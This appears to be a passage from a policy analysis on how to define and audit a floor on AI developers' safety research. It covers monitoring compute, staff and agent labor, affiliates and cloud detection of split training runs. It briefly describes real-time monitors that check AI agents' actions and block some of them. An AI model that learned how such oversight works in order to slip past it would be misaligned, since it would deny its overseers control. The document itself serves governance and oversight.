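Counting monitoring by its compute also discourages efficiency. If the developer caught the same problems with half the compute, its safety share would fall from 21.6 to 16.7 percent, and it would be out of compliance.

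These are reasons to treat monitoring as part of running powerful models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents close monitoring as a standard part of using models internally. Safeguard classifiers are even more clearly part of running models, since they use about a fifth as much compute as customer service in both of Dean and Larsen's allocations.

An OpenAI spokesperson described the monitoring expense as internal research that the company would not pass on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That settles who pays, but it doesn't make the monitoring count as research under a safety floor. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate how much the monitoring would count toward a floor.

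The reply is that monitoring reduces risk now, while research may take years to do so or may fail. IT之家 reported that in August 2026 Anthropic's real-time system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to more than 20,000 blocked actions. A separate system flagged around 100,000 records a week for further checks, and staff reviewed the 50 or so most serious. The figures don't show how many of the blocked actions would have caused harm, but stopping a few serious ones would justify a good deal of computing.

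A drafter can accept that reply without letting developers meet the floor with monitoring, by leaving monitoring out of both the research base and the safety total. The worst arrangement would be to keep it in the base and give no credit for it, because the developer's 9.6 units of monitoring would then add 1.9 units to its obligation, penalizing it for watching its own models. Dean and Larsen's log already lists monitoring as a separate type of work, with a link to whatever it monitors, so an auditor could remove it from both totals.

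The separate requirement for monitoring should specify what the developer has to monitor rather than how much compute to use. OpenAI's policy takes this form, covering all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, and all tool use by the more capable Astra. A developer that meets such a rule with less compute can use what it saves for other work.

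Research to build better monitors would still count toward the floor, including the computing used to train and test them. Trials on live work are harder to classify, because a monitor under test may also be protecting the company. One workable rule would count a trial only if it has a fixed end date and a written question to answer, and would count only the computing it uses beyond existing monitoring.

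## Counting staff and AI agents

A floor on research compute reserves chips for safety, but a company could still assign too few people to use them. To address this, a drafter can add a floor on labor, meaning the work of the company's staff and perhaps of its AI agents. Labor is harder to count than chips because people split their time between projects and there is no natural unit for counting agents' work.

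### Headcount, time and pay

Headcount is the number of people a company employs. Full-time equivalents account for people who split their time, so two people who each spend half the week on safety count as one. Payroll is what the company pays its staff, and logged hours measure how long they work on each project.

A hypothetical developer has 1,000 employees, 100 of them in safety teams. Forty of the 100 spend half their time on capabilities work. People in the safety teams earn an average of $600,000 a year and work 40 hours a week, while everyone else averages $800,000 and 50 hours.

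| Measure | Safety work | Base | Safety share | An easy way to raise the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10% | Rename a team |
| Full-time equivalents | 80 | 1,000 | 8% | Overstate the time that shared staff spend on safety |
| Logged hours | 3,200 a week | 49,000 a week | 6.5% | Charge general meetings to safety projects |
| Payroll | $48 million | $780 million | 6.2% | Give a safety executive a large award of shares |

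The share also depends on which employees the base includes. If 400 of the 1,000 work in sales, product design, law and administration, limiting the base to research and engineering raises the headcount share from 10 to 16.7 percent. This narrower base corresponds to research compute and has the same advantage, since hiring salespeople then creates no duty to do more safety research. Some engineers maintain software that every research team uses, and some managers supervise both safety and other research teams. A drafter could divide their time in proportion to the projects they support. A simpler and stricter rule would count them in the base but not as safety staff.

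A company with 1,000 employees, 100 of them in safety, could double its safety share of headcount from 10 to 20 percent by reclassifying 100 content moderators, security engineers and policy staff, whose work is arguably safety work. Moving 500 non-safety employees to a contractor would have the same effect, because headcount excludes contractors.

Counting safety staff by team can also miss people who do safety work on other teams. When OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, such a count would have fallen by about 25 even if all the remaining members had continued the same research elsewhere in the company.

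Payroll reflects seniority, which headcount ignores, but a few large awards can distort it. Epoch AI includes stock-based compensation when it breaks down AI companies' spending. If the example developer gave one safety executive $50 million in shares, safety's share of its payroll would rise from 6.2 to 11.8 percent without any additional research.

Full-time equivalents are the best of the four measures, provided that each person's time is classified by project and not by job title. An auditor could then classify each project once and apply the result to both staff time and computing. If a project's computing counts as capabilities work, so does the time staff spend on it. Timesheets alone would be weaker evidence, because staff may fill them in from memory and know which answer helps the company.

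Developers publish little that outsiders could use to calculate any of these shares. The measurements Anthropic released in September 2026 cover AI-led research, agent oversight and compute allocation, but not the number of safety staff. In a November 2026 report, OpenAI included a measure of how its researchers divide their time.

### How agents break a headcount

Suppose the same developer adds 9,000 agents, none of them working on safety, and the rule counts each agent as a person. Its safety share drops from 10 percent to 1 percent, although its safety teams have lost nobody.

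The developer could easily reach a 20 percent floor by putting 2,375 more agents on safety work. The agents would count even if each did only a simple task, such as summarizing one old safety paper.

A headcount floor that leaves out agents could miss most of a company's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If 20 of those people worked on safety, the company would meet a 20 percent floor even if its agents did almost all of the research and spent no time on safety.

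A drafter who wants to include agents has to choose a unit, and one of Anthropic's own safety experiments shows how much the choice matters. In April 2026 the company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress across the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed about 23 percent of that gap in around a week, while the agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

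The agents ran for ten times as many hours as the two researchers worked, assuming a 40-hour week. They cost less than two weeks' pay for two members of the example developer's safety teams. The equivalent of their work in human hours is a guess. At their early pace, the researchers would have needed about 340 hours to reach 97 percent, but they might have slowed down or never reached it.

### Instances, runtime, tokens, compute and human hours

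Counting instances means counting each running copy of an agent. This count is a poor measure of how much work the agents do because, as Wheatley notes, one agent can delegate dozens of tasks to subagents. A company could report one agent or fifty for the same job, and would choose the larger number for safety work and the smaller one for other work.

Runtime is harder to manipulate, and OpenAI uses it for its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the company divides total runtime, including that of subagents and agents working in parallel, by eight hours, so the figure equals 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human workday. If the example developer used agents at that ratio and none of them worked on safety, safety's headcount share would fall from 10 percent to 2.4 percent.

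Usage varies a lot from person to person. By June 2026 the top 1 percent of users at OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. A few enthusiasts in a safety team could therefore log more agent hours than dozens of colleagues combined. Runtime also falls when chips get faster, even if output stays the same, and it includes failed attempts. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference.

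Tokens measure how much text a model reads and writes. A small model can produce many tokens with little compute, so a company could fill its safety total with long, pointless chains of reasoning. Weighting tokens by the price customers pay would correct for model size, but the company sets that price. Use is also growing fast. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the agents that OpenAI's researchers use at customer prices. If use doubles every month, the last month of a quarter accounts for 57 percent of the quarter's total, so a company could raise its safety share for the whole quarter by concentrating safety work in the final weeks.

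Compute is the hardest unit to inflate without giving up other work, because each GPU-hour credited to safety is unavailable for anything else. A company can still inflate the safety total by using a larger model than a task needs, and it can hide other agents' compute in customer accounts. The logs described in the previous section help with both problems. Compute's main weakness is that it measures cost rather than usefulness. The supervision experiment achieved more than what two researchers managed in a week, but it would be a tiny share of a base worth billions of dollars.

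The last option is to count the hours people would have needed to produce the same output. This is the closest to the purpose of a labor floor, but also the easiest to exaggerate. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The example developer could add those four years to the roughly 83 years of work its 1,000 employees supplied in a month. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not have happened without Claude, so they did not replace four years of human work.

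Asking more people doesn't solve the problem. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI, but the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about risk. METR cited the survey's sample size and framing, and its own past difficulty getting calibrated answers to such questions.

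Output counts have similar flaws. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR wrote in a July 2026 note that some of the additional code may contribute nothing to research, for instance because people enjoy writing software with an agent. In another note that month, METR wrote that reports of agents' achievements are biased toward successes.

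### Anthropic's measure of AI-led research

In its September 2026 measure, Anthropic records who leads each piece of work instead of counting agents. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. The levels in between cover AI assistance, collaboration and leadership. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

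To apply the scale, the company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. According to IT之家, the company grouped the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, including 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. No task reached AL5. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent of all the work was at the collaboration level or above.

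These numbers show a rapid change in how the company works, but the amount of AI labor depends on how collaboration is counted. If only AI-led tasks count as AI labor, agents do 26 percent of the work. If collaboration counts as half, they do about 58 percent, and if it counts in full, more than 90 percent. The total also depends on how the company divides and weights its tasks, and a Claude model made the judgments. The measure doesn't separate safety tasks from capabilities tasks, although a company could do so with the same records.

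If EconoTimes is right, AI-led research took about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute, less than half its 26 percent share of the tasks. One likely reason is that people still direct the largest training runs. A drafter who used the task share to estimate how much compute agents use, or the compute share to estimate how much labor they supply, would be off by a factor of about two.

### METR's assessment of how far AI speeds up research

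Agents' labor should also show up in results, because models ought to improve faster when more labor goes into them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) approaches the question through results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

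*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

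The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

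METR estimates that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

Readers can't check the 80 percent, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In its companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated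 research.

nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models show one similar change, in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later. If so, AI agents would account for less of the acceleration. This explanation fits the public scores, and METR's remark about late 2025 partly supports it. But METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, and its staff had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

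Even a firm estimate of the acceleration would not show how much labor agents supply. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much labor would have to grow to double overall progress. Because training compute also improves models, researchers would have to find better algorithms two to three times as fast. Finding them takes compute as well as labor, so if the two matter equally, labor has to grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve times. In its July note on code output, METR guessed that 3.5 times would be enough to double the pace of research.

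These estimates don't all measure the same thing, but a drafter would have to pick one to convert agents into an equivalent number of people. For 1,000 employees, the result would range from 3,500 to 12,000 workers, depending on the estimate.

"Ten times the labor" could also mean either ten times as many workers or the same workers going ten times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speedup as the benefit of having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes. Cotra explains that this is worth more than hiring four times as many people, because ten people do not get ten times as much done as one.

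### Combining labor and compute

In Greenblatt's model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so a labor floor and a compute floor depend on each other. Doubling labor alone raises progress by 46 percent, doubling compute alone raises it by 37 percent, and doubling both doubles it.

Tadepalli uses the exponents to divide the credit for Anthropic's acceleration. If the company expands its research compute in proportion to the labor AI adds, 55 percent of their joint effect is attributed to AI and 45 percent to compute. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute. The split assumes that the unit price of compute does not rise as the company expands. If the price rises, the company will expand its compute less and AI's share of the credit will be larger.

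The same equation can compare safety research with everything else. Suppose safety has 20 percent of the labor and 5 percent of the compute, and other research has the rest. Safety's effective input, relative to the other side's, is

(20/80)^0.55 × (5/95)^0.45 = 0.466 × 0.266 = 0.124

or about an eighth. With 20 percent of both it would be a quarter.

| Safety's share of labor | Safety's share of compute | Effective input relative to other research |
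|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.12 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.11 |
| 47% | 5% | 0.25 |

A developer that devotes only 5 percent of its compute to safety would need to put nearly half its labor there to match one that devotes 20 percent of each. A 20 percent floor on headcount alone, or on compute alone, can therefore deliver half of what its drafter expected.

The calculation assumes that both kinds of research follow the same equation, that people and agents on each side are equally productive, and that neither side benefits from the other's discoveries. The first assumption is the most doubtful, because safety research usually needs less compute. Under Greenblatt's exponents, cutting safety's compute from 20 percent of the total to 5 percent reduces safety output by 46 percent. If safety's exponents were 0.2 on compute and 0.8 on labor, the loss would be 24 percent.

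The equation also lets one input make up for a shortage of the other. If labor and compute could not replace each other at all, the scarcer one would set the limit, and the developer with 20 percent of labor and 5 percent of compute would have an effective input of 0.05 rather than 0.12. The true figure could be above or below 0.12, but an imbalance between people and chips wastes some of whichever is more plentiful.

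### One combined base or two floors

A drafter could require safety to receive a share of labor and compute combined, but that total can count AI agents twice. Suppose a developer values its research resources as follows.

| Resource | Total | Used for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 10 |
| Chips running agents | 100 | 40 |
| Chips running experiments and training | 200 | 10 |

Safety has 60 units out of 400, or 15 percent. If the accounts list the agents under both labor and internal inference, safety has 100 out of 500, or 20 percent, and the developer meets a 20 percent floor without changing anything. If safety used none of the agents, double counting would lower its share from 5 percent to 4 percent. The error therefore favors a company that gives safety teams many agents and few chips for experiments.

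Listing each agent only once removes that error, but the combined base has two other faults. First, adding people to chips requires an exchange rate, and the obvious one is money. If the developer's compute spending quadruples while its payroll doubles, staff fall from 25 percent of the base to 14 percent, and the rule turns into a compute floor. Second, the developer can choose the cheaper way to comply. If the base is 400 units, a 20 percent floor requires 80, and the developer could supply all 80 in chips without employing any safety researchers. Under Greenblatt's equation, that arrangement produces no output unless agents do the research.

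Two separate floors avoid both faults. The first would apply to human research staff, counted in full-time equivalents, and the second to research compute, including the chips that run agents. In the example, safety has 10 percent of the staff and 50 of 300 units of compute, or 16.7 percent, so the developer would miss a 20 percent floor on either measure. Agents count only as compute, so none is counted twice and nobody has to decide how many people an agent is worth.

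The two floors don't need the same percentage. If safety research does need fewer chips, a drafter could require 20 percent of staff and 10 percent of compute, which gives an effective input of about 0.17 in Greenblatt's equation. The drafter would then have chosen both percentages deliberately, whereas a floor on only one input lets the company decide the other.

A company could meet both floors and still give its safety staff fewer agents than their colleagues. Suppose safety has 20 percent of the staff and 20 percent of the compute for experiments, but agents multiply the labor of its researchers by five and everyone else's by ten. Safety's effective input falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. A developer could show this difference by using its logs to report safety's share of the chips that run agents. A drafter could then require the company to offer safety researchers the same agent budget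 per person as the rest of its research staff.

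## Drawing the line around affiliates, cloud partners and contractors

The calculations so far treat a developer as one company that does all its own research. In practice, most frontier developers rent computers and buy data and services from outside firms, and some belong to larger corporate groups. A company that can't shrink its base by relabelling research can still shrink it by having someone else do the research. The drafter therefore has to decide whose computing the base includes.

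### Who owns and runs the computers

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives rough estimates for the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Rented from cloud companies |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 600,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centers in Memphis |
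| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | Its parent company |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Its parent company, with some rented capacity |

The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation if chips come into use three months after they are sold, or 12 million if the delay is six months. OpenAI's share was therefore 10 to 15 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent, and all five developers probably had less than half.

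A base that covered only the chips a developer owns would be close to zero for OpenAI and Anthropic. For companies that rent chips to rivals, it would include the rivals' research. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI is also renting capacity to Google (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). Under an ownership rule, xAI would owe safety work for experiments that Anthropic runs.

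The simplest starting point is to count each chip toward the compute base of the company that runs jobs on it, because that company decides what the chip computes. This holds even when a supplier is also an investor or competitor. For example, Amazon and Google are both investors in Anthropic and its main suppliers, and Google also competes with it.

A developer's contracts are not a reliable guide to how much compute it uses. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describes companies that may have committed to more capacity than they can use. If a developer rents 100 units and sublets 20, it should count 80, and its tenant should count the other 20.

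### A developer inside a conglomerate

OpenAI's computers mostly serve one business, while Alphabet's also run Google's search, advertising and cloud services. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers and runs Gemini models for businesses. DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or ads people see.

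A floor of 20 percent of the parent company's total AI compute would require Google to put 800,000 H100-equivalents toward safety, more than 40 percent of what DeepMind uses. The same floor would require 340,000 from OpenAI, even though Epoch AI can't tell which of the two had more compute for frontier AI.

Drawing the line around DeepMind alone has the opposite fault, since Google could shrink DeepMind's base by moving experiments to its advertising division, even though the same parent would still do the work. An auditor might find it hard to object, because the two divisions' research overlaps. Meta's recommender systems, for example, are large transformers, the same kind of neural network as a language model.

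A better definition would cover research on general-purpose models anywhere in the group and exclude the group's other computing. If DeepMind used 100 units for such research and the advertising division used 20, the base would be 120 units, and the chips Google used to rank advertisements would not count. The rule would be more work for a conglomerate than for a stand-alone developer, because the parent would have to keep a separate set of the same records for every division that does this research.

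### Where the work goes and what the books show

Once the base covers the developer's own jobs, work can still leave by several routes.

| Route | What the developer's books show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A sister company runs experiments | A service charge, or nothing if the parent pays | The sister's GPU-hours |
| A cloud partner trains a model and licenses it back | A license fee, or a smaller share of sales revenue | The whole training run and the experiments behind it |
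| A contractor sells synthetic data or graded trial runs | A purchase of data | The computing that produced and graded the data |
| A joint venture owns the chips | An investment and perhaps a fee for capacity | Jobs the venture runs itself |
| Researchers use another developer's model | A bill for a software service | The other developer's inference |

A joint venture's computing is easiest to count when the developer runs its own jobs on the venture's chips, because the developer's logs record those jobs like any other rented computing. It is harder to count when the venture has its own researchers and sends back only their findings.

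Licensing a model back from a partner can remove the most compute from the base in a single transaction. The partner may accept payment in kind, for example by selling the model to its own customers and keeping more of the revenue. The developer's accounts would then contain no payment an auditor could trace to a training run.

Contractors already sell developers much of what they need for reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, more than 35 companies sell environments, simulated settings where a model practices a task. A copy of a shopping or delivery website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. These purchases don't shrink the base much, because the contractor mostly supplies programmers' work and the computing begins when the developer's model practices on the copied site.

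Buying finished trial runs, by contrast, moves compute out of the developer's research log. In the earlier example of 16 attempts at a problem, the attempts took 32 units of compute and the training took 12. If a contractor ran and graded the attempts, the log would show 12 units instead of 44. If the contractor ran them on the developer's own model as a paying customer, the 32 units would appear in the developer's accounts as external inference that earned revenue.

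AI Futures Project proposes a ban on buying AI-generated data, which would spare the auditor from estimating how much computing a supplier used. But the ban would not stop a sister company from running experiments and sending back a better training method, because a method isn't data. It would also forbid some useful purchases, such as simulated attacks for testing safeguards, unless the drafter made an exception.

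Lifland adds that auditors would need to check whether a developer is using other companies' public models for its own AI research. This use may take little compute compared with a training run, but if a developer replaced its internal coding agents with a rival's, the agents' inference would no longer appear in its logs. The rival would record that inference as customer use, so a base that counts only research compute would miss it at both companies.

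Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly in each compute disclosure that they are not using external compute to get around the accounts. The executives who sign the disclosure would have a reason to ask their staff whether this is true, particularly if false statements carried legal liability.

### Four ways to bring the work back

Suppose a developer uses 15 of its 100 units of research compute for safety, 5 units short of a 20 percent floor. It then moves 25 units of capabilities work to an affiliate, which continues the same experiments and sends back all the results. The developer now reports 15 units of safety work out of 75, or 20 percent, although nobody has done any more safety research.

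A drafter could decide which outside work to count in the base based on who controls the company that does it, who pays for it, who benefits from it, or where it is done. The table shows the developer's safety share under each rule for three versions of the arrangement. In all three, the work is done in a data center that the developer does not run.

| Rule for counting outside work | Affiliate, developer pays | Affiliate, parent pays | Independent contractor, developer pays |
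|---|---|---|---|
| Count none of it | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Who controls the company | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Who pays | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Who benefits | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Where the work takes place | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Counting by location is the weakest rule. An inspector can easily check it by visiting a building and measuring its power supply, but a developer can avoid it by using another building. Counting by country would give developers a reason to move research abroad.

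Counting by benefit gives the right answer in every column but is the hardest rule to apply. Much research benefits everyone in the industry, so the rule would have to cover only unpublished results that the developer receives. Even then, if the affiliate shared its results equally with an unrelated company, the developer could argue that only 12.5 of the 25 units belong in its base, which would make its safety share 17.1 percent.

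Control and payment are easier to prove than benefit, using company registers and invoices, and each test includes research that the other misses. A workable rule would count all relevant research by the developer and its affiliates, plus any research they pay outsiders to do. The benefit test would apply only where a developer receives a model or unpublished research without paying a normal price for it, as in the licensing arrangement. The contractor would have to state the GPU-hours it used. If it sold the same data to three developers at the same price, each developer would count a third of those hours.

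Under the combined rule, the developer in the example is back at 15 percent. It and its affiliate must switch 5 units of capabilities work to safety, and either company can do it. The rule should also count the affiliate's existing safety work. If the affiliate already used 5 units of its own for safety, the group would have 20 units of safety work out of 105, or 19 percent.

### California's affiliate clause

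A drafter could borrow from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person". Control can be indirect, through a chain of other companies. Amazon and Google would not become Anthropic's affiliates merely by owning minority stakes, but the definition sets no percentage at which ownership becomes control. A drafter would need to add one and decide how to treat a joint venture owned equally by two companies.

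SB 53 uses the definition to decide which frontier developers are large enough to face its stricter duties. A developer qualifies if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A research company with no sales of its own therefore still qualifies if a sister company's revenue was above that threshold.

The test of 10^26 training operations has no matching clause and covers only operations the developer itself has used or intends to use. Suppose one affiliate uses 9 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and another uses 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. The model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, but the group could argue that neither company used enough to be a frontier developer. A court might reject that argument, but a drafter can avoid the dispute by applying the affiliate definition to compute as well as revenue.

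### What the US research tax credit gets right

The US research tax credit has had rules for similar arrangements for decades. Some of these rules would need adjustment before they could apply to a safety floor, because companies claiming the credit want the largest possible research total, while a developer under a floor wants the smallest possible base.

The R&D tax credit treats all members of a corporate group as one taxpayer, as the IRS's *TD 9205* explains. Under the IRS's *Aggregation of expenditures* (2011), the group calculates a single credit and then divides it among its members. According to the advisory firm Strike Tax's *R&D Tax Credits for Controlled Groups*, the group generally ignores payments between its members, so only the member that does the research counts the costs, even when another member pays for it.

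These rules suit a floor well. If a developer pays a sister company $10 million for research that cost the sister $6 million, the group counts $6 million. Moving work between group members or changing the price they charge each other doesn't change the total.

The Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for increasing research activities* treats outside contractors differently. A company can usually count only 65 percent of what it pays them for research. The figure is 75 percent for payments to certain nonprofit research consortia and 100 percent for some energy research by small businesses, universities and federal laboratories. A discount makes sense for a credit because part of a contractor's bill is profit and overhead.

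The same discount would reward outsourcing if it applied to the base of a floor. If the developer in the example moved its 25 units to a contractor and counted them at 65 percent, its base would be 91.25 units and its safety share 16.4 percent. By outsourcing 71.4 of its 85 units of capabilities work, it could reach 20 percent without any new safety research. Contracted capabilities work should therefore count in full. If the floor measures money, a discount could still apply to purchased safety work, for the same reason it applies in the credit.

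The credit also excludes research outside the United States, which keeps the subsidy at home. In a floor, the same exclusion would let a developer shrink the base by moving experiments abroad. Excluding research that someone else funds is more useful, because it stops the company doing the work from claiming what another company paid for.

A company can count rent for computers it uses in research, but must subtract any rent that it or another member of its group receives for nearly identical equipment. A floor on compute could likewise subtract any server capacity that a developer sublets.

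The detailed regulations show the risk of tying the base to a particular kind of machine. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* describes three tests from 1989, when companies rented time on mainframes. Someone else must own and operate the computer, it must be off the company's premises, and the company must not be its primary user. Cloud customers often don't know which servers they use or who else uses them. A developer that rented a whole data center would probably fail the third test, so a floor that copied that test would leave out the largest rentals.

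### Payments to affiliates in US health insurance

US health insurance has a percentage floor that allows payments within a corporate group to count toward it. Since 2011, insurers have had to spend at least 80 percent of premiums from individual and small-employer plans, and at least 85 percent from large-employer plans, on medical care and improving its quality. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers.

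Many insurers belong to groups that also own clinics or pharmacies, and what the insurer pays them for treatment or drugs counts as spending on care. Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and pays $76 in claims, including $20 to clinics that its parent owns. It owes its customers $4. If it pays those clinics 20 percent more for the same treatment, its claims reach $80 and it owes nothing. The $4 stays in the group as the clinics' profit.

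In *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019) studied how insurers responded to the floor as a whole by comparing how spending changed after the rule took effect at insurers that had been below the minimum and at those that had already met it. Claims rose almost one-for-one with an insurer's distance below the threshold, by 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market. Premiums did not change. The floor raised the spending it measured, but higher claims can mean more care or higher prices for the same care.

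An insurer can pay companies in its own group much more than it pays outsiders. *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* (Arnold and Fulton, 2025) compares what the insurer UnitedHealthcare paid Optum's medical practices with what it paid others. Optum and UnitedHealthcare have the same parent, UnitedHealth Group. Optum's practices received 17 percent more on average, and 61 percent more where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the market. Prices alone can't establish the reason, and the spending floor is only one possible motive.

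An AI developer could overstate its safety spending by buying research from a sister company at an inflated price. If the floor measured money, a study that cost the sister $10 million could count as $20 million of safety work. Counting the sister's GPU-hours prevents this, and so does ignoring payments within a group, as the tax credit does.

Affiliates can thus distort both the base and the safety total. A sister company that takes over capabilities work lowers the base, and one that overcharges for safety work raises the safety total. An affiliate rule that covers only the base would leave open the more efficient way to evade the floor, because under a 20 percent floor a one-dollar error in the safety total matters as much as a five-dollar error in the base.

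### Whether cloud providers could detect split workloads

Affiliate and payment rules only work if the outside work is known to exist. Cloud providers are a good source of evidence because they bill for the chips. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) examine whether providers could detect developers who split or disguise a large training run to stay below a legal threshold. They call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transactions to avoid money-laundering reports.

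Their method rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can support frontier training.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar measurements without reading the customer's code or data.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They can share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- A developer wants to finish training a frontier model within about 18 months.

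Providers already identify their customers and collect many of the measurements. Sharing the information is the least settled part because it would need new laws or voluntary agreements, and perhaps cooperation between countries.

In the first of the method's two steps, a provider compares each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of communication between servers. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total operations at about 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the former US reporting rule, to catch parts of a training run that has been split up.

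The second step adds up a customer's suspicious jobs, whether they run one after another, run at the same time and exchange a lot of data, or do a mixture of the two. If the combined total or speed is high enough for a frontier run, the provider marks the customer for inspection. Three consecutive jobs of 4 × 10^25 operations would each be below 10^26, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26. The speed threshold would be low enough that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10^26 operations, that is about 10^18 operations per second, the combined peak speed of roughly 1,100 Nvidia H800 chips.

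Seferis and Fist conclude that the method would detect jobs split over time, jobs split across accounts, and training disguised as something else. They argue that a disguise can only add activity, so it can't bring a job below the thresholds. The main exception is training in which separate groups of chips hardly communicate. Experiments on small models have cut communication about 500-fold, but they used only four servers with eight chips each. Even a 1,000-fold cut would leave detectable traffic at frontier scale.

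The paper bases these conclusions on scenarios and does not test the method on real workloads, so the method's rate of false alarms is unknown. The paper treats false alarms as preferable to missed training runs, which is reasonable if only a few companies can afford such runs and inspections are cheap.

For a safety floor, the method has two larger gaps. First, it starts from one customer's jobs, and a sister company is a different customer, so providers would have to know who owns each company before they could add the jobs together. Second, it is designed to find jobs that could form one frontier training run, whereas a research base includes thousands of experiments and a great deal of inference. A sister company could take over 25 units of small experiments without appearing to train a frontier model.

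The same records could support a simpler check. Each provider could report the total GPU-hours it sold to each large AI customer. The regulator could then group the customers by owner and compare the totals with the developers' disclosures. This would help the regulator spot affiliates missing from the disclosures, but it would not show which hours went to research. It would also miss chips that a group owns and runs itself, so the group would have to declare those separately.

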